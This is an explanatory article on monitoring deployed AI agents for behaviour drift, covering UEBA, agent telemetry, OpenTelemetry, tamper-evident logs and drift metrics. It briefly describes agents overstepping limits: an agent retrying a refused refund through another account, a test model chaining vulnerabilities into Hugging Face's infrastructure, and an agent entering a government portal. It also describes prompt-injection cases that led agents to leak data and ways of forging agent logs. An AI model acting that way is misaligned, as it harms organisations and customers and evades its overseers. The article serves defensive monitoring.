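# Detecting behaviour drift in deployed AI agents

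## From watching users to watching agents

Behaviour drift is a lasting change in how an AI agent behaves across many runs, whatever the cause. An AI agent is a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, that pursues a task over several steps by calling software tools and reading their results. Organisations now let agents read company data and act with real credentials. Much of the work of noticing when an agent stops behaving as intended falls to the security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks and faults and responds to them. The SOC's methods, however, were designed to detect employees, and intruders posing as employees, who misuse valid accounts.

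### A support agent and its tools

A company that sells accounting software might run a support agent. When a customer complains of a double charge, the agent reads her ticket, searches the company's documents for the refund policy, updates her billing record and sends her an email. Each step is a tool call, which consists of the agent's request to a tool, its arguments (such as a ticket number or search terms), its result and any error. Everything from the customer's request to the agent's last step makes up a run, which research papers also call a session or a trajectory. The agent may reach its tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface between language models and outside tools and data. The agent may have its own account or borrow an employee's permissions, and the difference matters a good deal for monitoring.

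These agents have access to ordinary workplace systems. The email-security vendor IRONSCALES surveyed 501 American IT and security professionals in 2026 and found that agents most often had access to ticketing and helpdesk tools (67%), followed by cloud storage (56%), email (49%) and internal file repositories (49%).

Vendors' surveys suggest that unintended or unauthorised actions by agents are also fairly common. ITPro's *AI agents have a mind of their own* reports that 49.8% of more than 380 professionals surveyed by Salt Labs, part of the vendor Salt Security, had confirmed or suspected such an action in the past year. In one confirmed incident in June 2026, an agent researching public spending on medicines gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics, including non-public files, according to Help Net Security's *Most companies count AI agents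 as insiders* (2026).

### How UEBA works for people

User and entity behaviour analytics (UEBA) learns what is normal for each account or machine and flags departures from it. The software collects events such as logins, file access, data transfers and administrative changes, and uses them to build a baseline, a statistical description of normal behaviour over a stated period. According to the vendor Palo Alto Networks, this baseline captures habitual hours, locations and access patterns, among other things. The software then compares new activity with the baseline and gives the account a risk score that rises with the severity of the departures.

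Suppose an accounts clerk logs in from Leeds at nine each weekday and opens the same three applications. One night at 3 a.m., her account connects from another country and starts copying the customer database. The score rises and an analyst gets an alert. The analyst can use the score only to decide where to look, because the clerk may be travelling and have a deadline to meet.

User behaviour analytics emerged in the early 2010s, according to IEEE's *User Behavior Analytics*, when organisations recognised that defending the edge of the network did little against threats operating through legitimate accounts. Signature-based detection, which matches activity against known attacks, also misses such threats, since a thief with a stolen password may do nothing that matches. IBM's *What is user and entity behavior analytics (UEBA)?* says the analyst firm Gartner coined the term UEBA in 2015 for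 tools that also watched servers, routers and other devices. IBM's *What is user behavior analytics (UBA)?* cites the company's own threat index for the claim that abusing valid accounts is still the most common way criminals break into networks. A valid credential shows that the login was correct, but not who is using the account or whether their purpose is legitimate.

Agents raise the same difficulty even more clearly. Earnest (2026), in *When AI agents go rogue*, a blog post from the software vendor OpenText, points out that an agent can slide into unsafe behaviour while authenticating correctly and using approved tools, with no malware and no failed logins. Endpoint detection and response (EDR), software that records processes, file changes and network connections on a computer, may therefore have little to flag. Many security chiefs already treat agents as a kind of employee. In a survey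 of 600 of them by the vendor Trellix, reported by Help Net Security, 78% included AI agents and machine identities in their definition of insider risk.

### Which assumptions fail

UEBA for people rests on several assumptions that hardly needed stating, because employees satisfied them.

Activity on an employee's account at 3 a.m. is worth investigating because people are usually asleep then, but a support agent answering customers on three continents is busy at that hour every night. The field security chief of Exabeam, a UEBA vendor, makes this point in TechRadar's *Enterprise AI needs a new model for behavioral intelligence*. IT Brew's *Telling the difference between an attacker and an internal AI agent* explains that when something tries to access a sensitive system at that hour, the SOC may be seeing an internal agent finishing a workflow or an automated attack. Timing still has some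 value, since a burst of activity at noon is unusual for an agent that reconciles invoices once a night. But monitoring can no longer rely on shared office hours, which made night-time activity suspicious for nearly everybody.

Limits on speed and volume also work poorly for agents. According to the Exabeam article, an agent can interact with dozens of services within seconds in a single workflow, so a threshold set at human pace would trigger an alert on every run. If the SOC raises the threshold for agents, it gives up a warning that catches bulk theft when people do it.

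A baseline also needs a history that can be tied to one user or agent. An employee keeps one account for years, but the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, observes that agents often operate on shared credentials, inherited permissions or delegated access. Agents can also be very short-lived. In Help Net Security's *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior*, one software company's security chief gave the example of AI activity that lasts 30 seconds on a virtual machine, where the security team may see the network traffic but struggle to tell which agent produced it. An agent created for a single job has no history of its own, so at best the SOC can compare it with other agents doing similar jobs. This is probably the easiest of the failures to fix, at least for long-lived agents, because an organisation can give each one its own account.

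User monitoring also assumes that one person is behind each account. Suppose the support agent borrows the permissions of Maria, a member of the support team. Her account's records now mix her activity with the agent's, and her baseline gradually shifts to include the agent's hours and speed. A thief who uses her password at 3 a.m. will then look less unusual, so the agent has weakened the monitoring of human activity on the account. In a survey commissioned by Aembit and cited by ITPro, 68% of organisations could not accurately distinguish agent activity from human activity.

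A stable role is harder to replace. The clerk opens the same applications because her job stays the same from month to month. If the accounting company launches a payroll product, the support agent may start reading a payroll repository that is new to it because customers have started asking about payroll. Simon Hunt, chief product officer of the security vendor Securonix, lists unfamiliar repositories and rarely used tools among the changes worth attention, but grants that they may have a reasonable explanation. Changes to the agent itself also make its behaviour harder to interpret. The vendor ARMO notes that a revised prompt can alter the order of tool calls and a new MCP connection can add destinations. According to ARMO, a tight baseline generates alerts on every such change, while a loose one catches nothing meaningful.

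People were never perfectly regular either, and their habits change. A healthcare security leader described authorised users who log in several times in three months and then stay away for six months or a year. *When the Baseline Changes* (Britton and Harrison, 2026), a blog post from the vendor Abnormal AI, relays the view of the company's security chief that command-line queries from an accounting team used to be a reliable sign of compromise. But accountants now generate code with language models.

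The last assumption is that users show restraint. Employees often hold more permissions than their jobs need, but most never explore what the extra ones allow. Hunt argues that agents explore the limits of their permissions much faster than any person could, and without any sense of what is appropriate. Sloppy permissions that did little harm for years can then become a practical problem.

The comparisons that still work for agents are with the agent's own past and with its assigned task. To compare an action with the task, a security team needs to know what the task was, whose permissions the agent used and how the action fitted the task. UEBA for people mostly didn't need to know the task, because the person's job title stood in for it.

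### Drift, anomalies and their causes

An anomaly is a single event or run that departs from the baseline. If the support agent opens the personnel files one night, that is an anomaly. Drift lasts. If over six weeks the agent goes from reading two documents per ticket to reading nine, it has drifted, though no single run along the way need have looked odd. Both words describe a pattern in the records and leave its cause open. Four explanations matter most to a SOC:

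| Explanation | Definition | Example with the support agent |
|---|---|---|
| Malfunction | A fault in the tool, the connection, the configuration or the agent's stored state | The agent's access token for the billing system has expired, and every update returns an error |
| Incomplete training | The model never learned to do the step correctly, or to recognise when to stop | The agent keeps sending dates in a format that the billing tool rejects |
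| Manipulation | Someone has changed the agent's behaviour through its inputs, memory, tools or credentials | A ticket carries hidden instructions to email out other customers' records |
| Unauthorised persistence | A working, unmanipulated agent keeps seeking a way past a refusal because its task seems to require it | The billing tool refuses a large refund, and the agent tries to issue it through another account |

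Manipulation can cause drift, but writing on the subject often lists drift alongside its causes. DQ Channels, in an article on products from the security company CrowdStrike, writes that an agent can be manipulated "or drift away from its intended role", as though these were alternatives. An attacker who plants a false instruction in the agent's long-term memory may cause drift by shifting every later run, while a hidden instruction in one ticket may produce a single strange run and no drift. Earnest more accurately traces unsafe drift to misconfiguration, prompt injection, logic gaps or compromise. The distinction matters in practice because an analyst who closes a case with the word "drift" has not yet explained the cause.

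Any of the four causes can be present without a departure from the baseline. An agent with incomplete training may have failed in the same way since its first day, in which case the baseline already includes the failure and the agent looks steady. The weakness shows up as drift only when something exposes it, such as a new kind of ticket. A legitimate change, such as the payroll product or a planned replacement of the model, can also cause a departure when none of the four causes is present.

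Prompt injection manipulates an agent through instructions hidden in content it reads, which the agent then follows as if its user had given them. Agents are exposed to it simply by doing their work. It works because a language model receives both its instructions and the content it reads as text, with no reliable barrier between them, so a sentence in a customer's ticket can act as a command to a support agent. Help Net Security's *Enterprises are racing to secure agentic AI deployments* (2026), drawing on a report by Cisco, describes a real case in which a malicious issue on GitHub, the code-hosting site, carried hidden instructions that reached an agent through an MCP server, hijacked it and made it leak data from private repositories.

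An agent can show unauthorised persistence without an attacker being involved. Hunt's example is the July 2026 incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In testing, an OpenAI model reportedly chained vulnerabilities together, gained broader access and reached Hugging Face's infrastructure while pursuing its objective. The testers had reduced its safeguards, so the episode is a poor guide to how often a deployed support agent would do anything similar, but it does show that the task alone can lead an agent to take a harmful sequence of actions. Jon Baker of the security company AttackIQ told IT Brew that an attacker working through an AI agent might not look very different from an organisation's own agent pushing against its guardrails. A departure from expected behaviour is therefore not enough evidence to identify its cause.

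### Where practice stands in late 2026

Security vendors have begun applying user and entity behaviour analytics (UEBA) to AI agents. In September 2025, Exabeam introduced what it calls the first such product, according to BetaNews' *Exabeam delivers greater insight into behavior of AI agents*. Securonix promotes its version as agent and entity behaviour analytics, and CrowdStrike has announced one that learns the normal behaviour of both an agent and its owner.

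It is less clear how ready their customers are. The most direct evidence is a survey of 525 cybersecurity professionals at organisations with more than 1,000 employees, which Abnormal AI published in November 2026, according to IT Brew. Abnormal AI has a commercial interest in the answer, since its *News & Press* page advertises a product that detects risky or malicious agent behaviour in cloud environments.

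In the survey, 43% of respondents named AI agents as the area where their organisations would invest most in behavioural monitoring over the next two years. Connections between applications came second, at 14%. Respondents named only their top priority, so these figures don't measure how much their organisations plan to spend. Abnormal AI also reported that 46% called themselves "not at all effective" at establishing what normal looks like for agents. Geller (2026), in *Companies struggle to know what normal looks like for AI agents*, described this as being unable to establish safe baselines, which is a somewhat stronger claim than a low self-rating.

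About two in five respondents rated their organisations very or extremely effective at agent baselines, which leaves roughly 14% between the extremes. That is an oddly small share for the middle of a rating scale. It could reflect a real divide between organisations that track their agents and those that do not, or come from the question's wording.

IT Brew also reports that 87% of respondents described behavioural baselining as mostly or comprehensively in operation. This need not contradict the 46%, because the 87% refers to baselining in general. While 76.2% keep baselines for user sign-ins, only about half keep them for agents. About 72% said they are better prepared to detect unusual behaviour from non-human identities than from people, which is harder to reconcile with their lower coverage of non-human identities. Perhaps they were thinking of service accounts that run the same backup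 every night. The 43.6% figure for difficulty in defining normal behaviour probably comes from a separate question about obstacles to baselining, and should not be read as a second measurement of the 46%.

All of these are self-assessments, and the favourable ones deserve the most doubt. In another survey, by the Cloud Security Alliance, 68% of respondents reported high confidence in their visibility into AI agents, yet 82% had discovered previously unknown agents in the past year. A team cannot have a baseline for an agent it does not know exists. Records are often incomplete even for known agents. Only 12.5% of Salt Labs' respondents said they could consistently trace an agent's complete path from the initial instruction through its tools to the outcome.

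## What an agent's logs record

An analyst has to join records from several places to trace an agent's path from instruction to outcome. A billing system's log may show a refund and the account that issued it. To learn why the agent issued it, the analyst also needs the agent's telemetry, the records its software sends out about its own operation.

### One run in three sets of logs

Suppose a customer, Ms Okafor, writes in ticket 4417 that the company charged her £49 twice. The support agent runs on a company server that also runs endpoint detection and response (EDR) software. The agent reads her ticket, looks up the refund policy, sends a refund request that times out, sends it again and emails her.

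| Step | EDR record | Agent telemetry |
|---|---|---|
| Read the ticket | The agent's process connects to the helpdesk server | The ticket tool, the argument 4417 and the customer's message |
| Look up the policy | The process opens a file called refund-policy.pdf | The search terms, the passage found and reasoning text noting that duplicate charges qualify |
| Issue the refund | The process connects to the billing server | The refund tool, £49 to Ms Okafor's account and a timeout error |
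| Try again | The process connects to the billing server | The same tool and arguments, with the result "accepted" |
| Email the customer | The process connects to the mail server | The recipient and the text of the email |

An analyst can tell from the EDR records that a familiar program opened an ordinary file and contacted servers it contacts all day, but not whether the second billing connection was a retry or a separate refund. The telemetry shows that it was a retry after a timeout. The first request may still have gone through without a reply arriving in time, so she has to check the billing system's own log to see whether Ms Okafor received £49 or £98.

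Now suppose the ticket contains a hidden instruction to email out other customers' records. The EDR records could look almost the same, because the agent connects to the same mail server. The telemetry would show an unfamiliar recipient and the text of the ticket that prompted the email.

*ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a monitoring system at Uber, gives a similar example for coding agents. A user asks for a summary of a ticket in Jira, a task tracker, and the agent reads SSH keys, credentials for logging in to other computers, and then makes a web request. EDR would record the file read and the connection, but a developer's agent might do both for good reasons, depending on what the user asked for.

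One advantage of EDR over telemetry is that its records don't depend on the agent's software, so they can exist even when the agent's telemetry is missing or false.

### The fields an investigator needs

| Field | Question it answers | Entry in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identity | Which agent acted? | The support agent, not the invoicing agent on the same server |
| Person it acts for | Whose permissions did it use? | Maria, on the support team |
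| Model and prompt version | Had anyone changed the agent beforehand? | A new prompt since Tuesday |
| Parent agent | Did another agent assign the work? | None |
| Tool | What kind of action was it? | Refund |
| Arguments | What exactly did the agent request? | £49 to Ms Okafor's account |
| Result | What came back? | Accepted |
| Error type | How did the call fail? | Timeout, on the first attempt |
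| Source of the content read | Where could an instruction have come from? | Ticket 4417, written by someone outside the company |
| Sequence number | Is any entry missing, and what came first? | 211, 212, 213 |

The source of the content is easy to leave out because it does not describe an action, but without it an analyst looking at a harmful email has little chance of telling prompt injection from a malfunction. Li and colleagues showed its value by reproducing an attack that the security company Zenity Labs had published. An email automatically created a Jira ticket containing hidden instructions. When a user's coding tool fetched the ticket, the agent read local configuration files and sent credentials out over the web. The researchers used the records to link the outgoing data to the credential access and the injected ticket. This was a controlled test, so it shows that the records can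 support such a trace, but not how often a team would manage one during a real attack.

### OpenTelemetry's conventions

Agents built with different software tend to record these fields under different names, which makes them hard to search together. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that publishes common formats for telemetry, has been developing shared field names for generative AI. Its basic unit is the span, a record of one operation with a start and an end. Linked spans form a trace. For example, a run of the support agent might produce one span for the whole run, with a span beneath it for each call to the model or a tool.

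OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* includes fields for the agent's ID, name and version, the conversation, the data source and the type of error. It also has separate fields for the model that the software requested and the model that responded. If the provider changes which version it serves as "gpt-4" while the software keeps requesting that name, the second field can show the change.

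The only fields required in every agent span are the name of the operation and the name of the AI provider. Software should fill in most of the others when the information is available, so a log can follow the conventions without identifying the agent. The agent spans have no field for the person the agent acts for, so an organisation has to add that itself. They also have no separate field for the prompt version. If a developer edits the prompt and forgets to change the agent's version number, the log will not show the edit unless it includes the prompt's full text.

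By default, OpenTelemetry does not record the system instructions, the user's messages or the message history, which includes tool arguments and results. These fields are "opt-in", and OpenTelemetry warns that messages are likely to contain personal data. With the default settings, the support agent's log might show that a refund call timed out but not whose account the agent was trying to credit. A security team that assumes its developers have turned on OpenTelemetry should check whether these fields are enabled before it needs the records.

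Teams that use telemetry to study performance often save money by keeping only a sample of their traces. A sample is enough to measure average response times, but an investigator needs the particular run in which something went wrong.

The conventions are still changing. Greptime (2026), a database vendor, lists revisions across five releases, including a new structure for chat history, conventions for MCP and changes to how spans describe calls to an agent. In May 2026 the conventions still had "Development" status, with no public date for a stable version. OpenTelemetry's notice *Moved* directs readers to a separate repository for the generative AI work. TrueFoundry, an AI infrastructure vendor, also describes that work as still in Development.

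Changes to OpenTelemetry's conventions matter to a SOC because its saved searches depend on field names. One release replaced the field `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`. OpenTelemetry tells makers of existing software not to switch versions by default, so two agents in the same company can use different names for the same thing. A search written for one will miss the other without producing an error. The conventions are probably still a better starting point than a private format, provided the team records which version each agent uses.

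### Collecting from the endpoint or at a gateway

A common format is useful only if something collects the records. Many coding agents run on employees' laptops, in products that the employer did not build and cannot easily modify. Uber's answer was the ADR Sensor, a small program on each laptop that reads the files these products already keep. (ADR stands for Agentic AI Detection and Response.)

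Three coding tools, Cursor, Cline and Claude Code, store their histories locally in small databases and text files. A sensor deployed at Uber reads these stores, matches related entries and rebuilds each run from the user's prompt through the agent's reasoning and tool calls to the outcome. It also records which MCP servers the agent could reach and which software packages were installed on the laptop, and forwards everything to Uber's central systems for analysis. Li and colleagues report that the sensor runs once an hour and takes 0.182 seconds on average. After more than ten months, the deployment had reached over 7,200 computers and was processing more than 10,000 agent sessions a day, which is good evidence that the approach works at the scale of a large company.

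All of those computers were company MacBooks, though. The sensor would not help with the support agent, which runs on a server and may not keep this kind of local history. Any other coding tool would need its own reader, and a reader could stop working when a tool's developer changes the storage format. The sensor also depends on files that the employee's account can probably edit, so an agent running under that account might be able to delete part of its history before the next collection.

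The main alternative is a gateway, a server that sits between agents and the models or tools they use and records the traffic passing through it. Li and colleagues concede that a gateway is easier to implement, but object that it requires changes to the software running the agent, does not work with streamed responses, and misses context such as the laptop's configuration. They suggest that agents could attach the user's request and the agent's reasoning to each tool call in a new MCP field, so that a gateway could record more of the context.

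These are design arguments from the people who built the sensor, and the paper does not report a test of a gateway. How much a gateway misses also depends on which traffic it handles. If it covers only MCP tools, it will miss files the agent reads with a built-in command. If it also covers traffic to the model, it should capture many such commands, because the agent's software usually sends their results back to the model. Neither arrangement helps when an employee connects an agent through a personal account that bypasses the gateway.

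For a server-based agent like the support agent, a gateway seems the more natural choice, preferably alongside telemetry from the agent itself. A gateway receives each tool call before the tool does, so it can refuse the call, whereas an hourly sensor can only report it afterwards. If actions are spread evenly through the hour, the sensor's records wait about 30 minutes on average before anyone can analyse them, while an agent can read a credential and send it out in seconds.

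At Uber, an exposed credential had often already left the company by the time the system reported it. The sensor was still useful for reconstructing what had happened, but the security team needed to catch credentials earlier. It added hooks, small programs that Cursor and Claude Code run at set points in the agent's work and that can block a step. Uber's hook scans each prompt for text that looks like a password or key before the prompt goes to the agent. Of the 212 strings it flagged, 206 were real credentials, a precision of 97.2%. The paper doesn't report how many it missed, and Li and colleagues note that such simple pattern checks fail against attacks that can't be detected without understanding what a tool does.

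### Missing and forged entries

Even a company that collects records from every agent may struggle to combine them. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) lists "fragmented logging across distributed infrastructure" as a barrier to monitoring. The report, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in March 2026 as AI 800-4, draws on 87 papers and on three workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. One of those papers points out that communication delays make it impossible to record the state of every agent in a large system at the same instant.

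In Ms Okafor's case, the helpdesk, the billing system, the mail server and the model provider may each keep a log, with its own clock and its own way of identifying the request. Matching the entries by time could fail, because an agent handling 40 tickets at once may issue several refunds in the same second. A shared identifier sent with each request would solve this, but only if the organisation running each tool keeps the identifier in its log. TrueFoundry notes that OpenTelemetry's MCP conventions include a way to pass one along.

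The NIST report is good evidence that practitioners encounter fragmented logging, but it did not measure how many organisations have the problem or how many investigations fail because of it.

Fragmented logs are incomplete by accident, but an intruder may also delete entries or insert false ones. *Agent Event Behaviour Analysis (AEBA)* (Sharif, 2026) proposes an event format intended to make such tampering visible. AEBA is a proposal from one company, CyberSecAI Ltd, where its only author works, and has not been adopted as a standard. Sharif submitted it as an individual Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can post with the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many internet standards. The current version is dated 26 August 2026 and expires in February 2027.

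Each AEBA event describes one action. It must contain the agent's ID, the ID of the system running the agent, the time, the type of event, a sequence number and a payload. For a tool call, the payload might hold the tool's name, the arguments and the outcome. The agent or the system running it signs the event with a private key. The program that collects the events checks each signature and rejects any event that fails.

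Every event also contains a hash of the one before it. A hash is a short fingerprint of a piece of data, and even a small change to the data produces a different hash. If an intruder edits event 212 so that a refund of £4,900 reads £49, the event no longer matches its own signature or the hash stored in event 213. If she deletes event 212 instead, the numbering jumps from 211 to 213 and the stored hash refers to a missing event. She would need the signing key to rebuild the chain, and even then the new version would conflict with any copies that had already reached the collector.

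A signature shows which key signed an event, but not whether the event is true, so an intruder who controls the system running the agent can sign false events. She can also prevent an action from producing an event, which leaves no gap in the numbering. If she deletes the most recent events, nobody will notice a break until a later one arrives. Independent records help most in these cases. If EDR shows a connection to the billing server, or the billing log shows a refund, and the agent's log has no matching tool call, the analyst knows to distrust the agent's log.

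The recommended timing rules would also make AEBA awkward to combine with an hourly sensor. To stop intruders from replaying old events, Sharif suggests rejecting those more than 300 seconds old, unless the organisation has set up a special procedure for late arrivals. Most of what an hourly sensor delivers would be too old. The draft requires each event to include a one-time value to expose replayed copies, but its list of mandatory fields has no such value, unless the event's unique ID is meant to serve as one. The draft gives a hypothetical example of detection but no test results.

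### Recording planned changes

AEBA requires a signed event whenever someone changes the agent's deployment, for example by installing new code, updating a dependency or moving to another model version. If the agent's behaviour shifts abruptly without such an event beforehand, the system raises an alert. This requirement would be worth copying even if nobody adopts the rest of the draft.

Suppose the support agent goes overnight from reading two documents per ticket to reading nine. An analyst can't tell from tool-call records alone whether the company changed the agent or something went wrong. If the log shows that a developer installed a new model at 2 a.m., she has a likely explanation, and she can test it by running the old and new versions on the same tickets. If the log shows no change and the company records every change, she has a reason to look for a fault or an intruder. If the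 company records changes only sometimes, she can conclude very little from a missing entry.

The draft's examples of deployment changes do not include prompt changes, but these should probably count, as should changed tool descriptions and new MCP connections. If a provider updates a model without changing its name, the company has no deployment event to sign, so it also needs to log which model answered each request.

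A record of a change doesn't prove that the change caused the shift, or that it was safe. A developer may unknowingly install a malicious dependency through the normal process, with a valid signature. Sharif accepts that his framework cannot replace checks on software before deployment. A slow drift over six weeks is even harder to trace, because the company may have recorded a dozen changes in that time, any of which could be the cause.

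### Short-lived and nested agents

Agents can also hand work to other agents. The support agent might ask one sub-agent to search the policy documents and another to draft the email. If the logs record all three under the same name, their work will look like one agent's, and an analyst may investigate the wrong agent.

Honeycomb, which sells software for analysing telemetry, recommends giving each sub-agent its own name and having the calling agent record the handover. The sub-agent then records its own model and tool calls. In Honeycomb's product, a span with no agent name appears as "Unknown". These rules make the order of events clear, but they rely on every agent reporting its name accurately.

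As a further check, AEBA requires the parent agent to sign a record when it creates a child agent or passes authority to one. The child may not receive broader permissions than its parent. The signed record can also reveal a missing log. If the parent's log shows that it created an email agent, but the collector never receives an event from that agent, the analyst knows that something is missing even though the parent's own numbering has no gap.

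Neither format requires a record to identify the person who made the original request. If Maria asks the support agent for help and it creates a sub-agent, which creates another, the last agent's log may identify only the agent that created it. An analyst then has to trace the action back one agent at a time, and can't connect it to Maria if a single record is missing. Copying Maria's identity and the original task's ID into every record would be safer.

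When a short-lived agent's temporary virtual machine shuts down after, say, 30 seconds, the agent's local files usually disappear with it. A sensor that collects files hourly would almost always miss them, so the agent has to send its records elsewhere while it runs. Each run also needs a unique ID, so that an analyst can distinguish it from the thousand others that day, and a label for the type of agent, so that she can compare it with runs of similar agents.

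Rao and colleagues found that agent identifiers are not yet standard or mature. An organisation can set its own rules for the agents it builds, but those rules stop applying when an outside supplier's agent takes over part of the task.

### The privacy cost of storing prompts

The log fields that help an investigator most often reveal the most about people. Ms Okafor's ticket may include her address and bank details. Prompts to a coding agent may contain passwords, unreleased plans or an employee's complaints about her manager. A company that stores this data for security creates another collection of sensitive data that an intruder might want.

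Removing names does not fully hide users' identities. Rao and colleagues cite research warning that timestamps and details of an agent's activity could help an outsider identify its user, even when the agent's identifier reveals nothing. They also cite legal limits on sharing activity logs, which may contain personal data that a company cannot pass on without consent. The company's contracts with business customers may forbid sharing too. These limits can obstruct an investigation that involves more than one company, such as when the support agent's company needs logs from the supplier of its billing tool.

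Uber keeps its agent telemetry for 13 months and restricts access to security staff. According to Li and colleagues, it encrypts the data in transit and automatically scans it to remove passwords and other secrets where possible. Its legal, privacy and risk teams reviewed the system before deployment. Thirteen months is long enough to investigate an attack that nobody noticed for most of a year, but it also means keeping a year of employees' prompts, almost none of which will be relevant to an investigation.

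Redaction can also make an analyst's work harder. If the scanner replaces a leaked password with a blank, the analyst can see that a leak occurred but may not know which password to change. The scanner could preserve much of the useful information by recording the secret's type and owner before removing its value. Customer messages are harder to redact because a hidden instruction can look like ordinary text, so a filter might remove it along with the personal details.

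Deletion also conflicts with tamper protection. Sharif's draft requires systems to support legal requests for erasure, but Sharif acknowledges that erasing data may break part of the signed chain. If the company deletes Ms Okafor's message from event 212, the event will no longer match its signature or the hash in event 213, just as if an intruder had edited it. The company could instead store the message separately and put only its hash in the signed event, with a random value mixed in so that nobody can guess short messages by trial and error. It could then delete the message and the random value while leaving the chain intact. An analyst could still show that the agent had read something at that point in the run, but could no longer find out what it was.

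## Measuring drift against a baseline

Once a company has reasonably complete logs, it can check whether an agent has changed by comparing recent log data with older data. The security team has to decide whose behaviour to compare, which features to count, which period to treat as normal and how to measure the difference between that period and the recent one. None of these choices has a settled answer. Rao and colleagues call validated methods for monitoring deployed AI "nascent", and they list detecting drift as an unsolved challenge and how often to monitor as an open question.

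### Units and features

A single baseline for the whole agent is often too broad. Suppose a password ticket takes the support agent three steps and a billing ticket takes nine. If billing tickets rise from 20% to 50% of the total, the agent's average goes from 4.2 steps to 6, even though it handles each kind of ticket exactly as before. Separate baselines for each task type avoid this false alarm, and separate ones for each version of the model and prompt stop the team from mixing behaviour from two systems. But three task types and four versions make twelve baselines, each with about a twelfth of the data, so a team can only divide its records this finely if the agent handles a lot of tickets.

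The Amazon Web Services (AWS) guidance *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* suggests tracking how many reasoning steps the agent takes, how often it chooses each tool, how often it escalates to a person, how many tasks it completes and how its confidence scores are distributed. AWS argues that response times and error rates are not enough, because subtle drift appears first in behaviour. That is plausible, but AWS offers no data for it and sells the anomaly-detection service that the guidance recommends.

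AEBA, the event format that Sharif proposed, has a somewhat different minimum list. It includes events per minute, the mix of event types, the number of distinct tools in use, the cost per task, the concentration of payments among recipients and, where relevant, the agent's usual hours. Payment concentration is useful for any agent that handles money. If the support agent began sending most of its refunds to one account, its payment concentration would rise, but its tool mix and error rate could still look normal.

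Counts also miss changes in the order of an agent's actions. An agent that used to check the refund policy before issuing a refund, and now checks it afterwards, makes the same calls in the same proportions. Rath (2026), in *Agent Drift*, proposes comparing sequences by Levenshtein distance, the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into the other. Rath also tracks the arguments sent to each tool, which would reveal if the support agent's typical refund rose from £40 to £90.

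Features can also change in relation to one another. If errors used to occur mostly in long runs and now occur mostly in short ones, the average error rate and the average length may both stay the same. *Runtime Uncertainty Monitoring for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems Using Bayesian Networks* (2026) includes a measure of this kind of change. It calculates the correlations between all the numerical features in each period and reduces the difference between the two sets of correlations to a single number.

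### The reference period and peer groups

AWS advises collecting data for two to four weeks before relying on the baseline. Two weeks include each day of the week twice, which is enough to show weekly patterns, such as busy Mondays, but not monthly ones, such as a rise in invoices at the end of the month. AWS then recommends a rolling baseline, which drops the oldest data as new data arrives. It suggests weekly windows for agents that developers are still changing and monthly or longer windows for stable ones.

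Sharif recommends two windows, a rolling one of 24 hours and a long-term one of 90 days, and requires the monitoring system to score new behaviour against both. AWS's two to four weeks is the history a team needs before it starts, while Sharif's windows are what it should maintain afterwards. A team could follow both recommendations by starting with four weeks of data and letting the long window grow to 90 days.

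Each of Sharif's windows has a weakness when used alone. The 24-hour window compares Monday's work with Sunday's, so it will often show a change when nothing is wrong. The 90-day window suits an agent that stays the same for three months. If developers revise the prompt every fortnight, 90 days will span about six versions, and the average may describe none of them. Neither AWS nor Sharif reports testing the recommended periods, so a team should treat them as starting points.

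A new agent has no history to use as a baseline, but it may have peers to compare it with. In AEBA, the monitoring system compares each agent with its peer group, a named set of agents that share a purpose, deployment, framework or role. If a company runs twenty regional support agents and a new one makes 15% of its calls to the email tool while the others make 2%, the new agent stands out on its first day. If customers' requests change across all regions, all twenty agents should shift together, which makes the cause easier to recognise.

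Sharif requires a recognised authority to sign each group's membership list, which must have an expiry date. Otherwise an agent could claim to belong to a group with looser norms, such as the marketing agents, which send email all day.

Peer agents are a poor baseline when the cause of the drift affects them too. Twenty agents that use the same model will all change when the provider updates it, and a false instruction in a shared policy document could mislead all of them at once. An agent that differs from the rest may then be the one that is still working properly.

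### Measuring the distance

For a tool mix, a common measure of distance is the population stability index (PSI). The formula is

PSI = Σ (a − e) ln(a/e)

where e is a category's share in the baseline, a is its recent share, ln is the natural logarithm and the sum runs over all the categories. The index is zero when the two mixes are identical and grows as they diverge.

Suppose the support agent's calls fall into four categories and its mix changes as follows.

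| Type of call | Baseline share | Recent share | Contribution to the PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | 70% | 50% | 0.07 |
| Search | 20% | 20% | 0.00 |
| Write | 8% | 15% | 0.04 |
| Send | 2% | 15% | 0.26 |

The total is about 0.37, above the customary alarm level of 0.25. Reads fell by 20 percentage points and sends rose by only 13, but sends account for 70% of the total because their share is now more than seven times what it was. Security teams usually want this weighting, since a large relative increase in a rare action tends to be more interesting than a dip in a common one.

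The population stability index (PSI) doesn't account for what an agent's actions do. If the agent starts using a delete tool for one call in a thousand, the PSI barely changes, even though a busy agent could destroy a lot of records at that rate. A team needs separate rules for actions like that.

Some measures, such as response time and cost, are continuous. According to *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a paper on auditing the brands that chatbots recommend, commercial monitoring tools generally use the PSI for categories and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test for continuous measures. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If 80% of tickets used to cost under 5p and now only 55% do, the gap at 5p is 25 percentage points. The test also estimates how likely a gap that large would be by chance. For an agent with a million calls a month, even a trivial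 change will look statistically significant, so the size of the gap matters more than its significance.

### False alarms from small samples

The opposite problem affects agents with few calls. Even if an agent hasn't changed, a small sample of its calls will rarely match the baseline exactly, and the PSI counts the mismatch as distance.

For small differences, ln(a/e) is roughly (a − e)/e, so each term in the sum is roughly (a − e)²/e. The total is then roughly the chi-squared statistic divided by the number of calls. With four categories there are three degrees of freedom, because the shares must total 100% and any three determine the fourth. The average PSI from chance alone is therefore about 3 divided by the number of calls. For 1,000 calls that is 0.003, which is negligible, but for 10 calls it is 0.3, which is above the alarm level.

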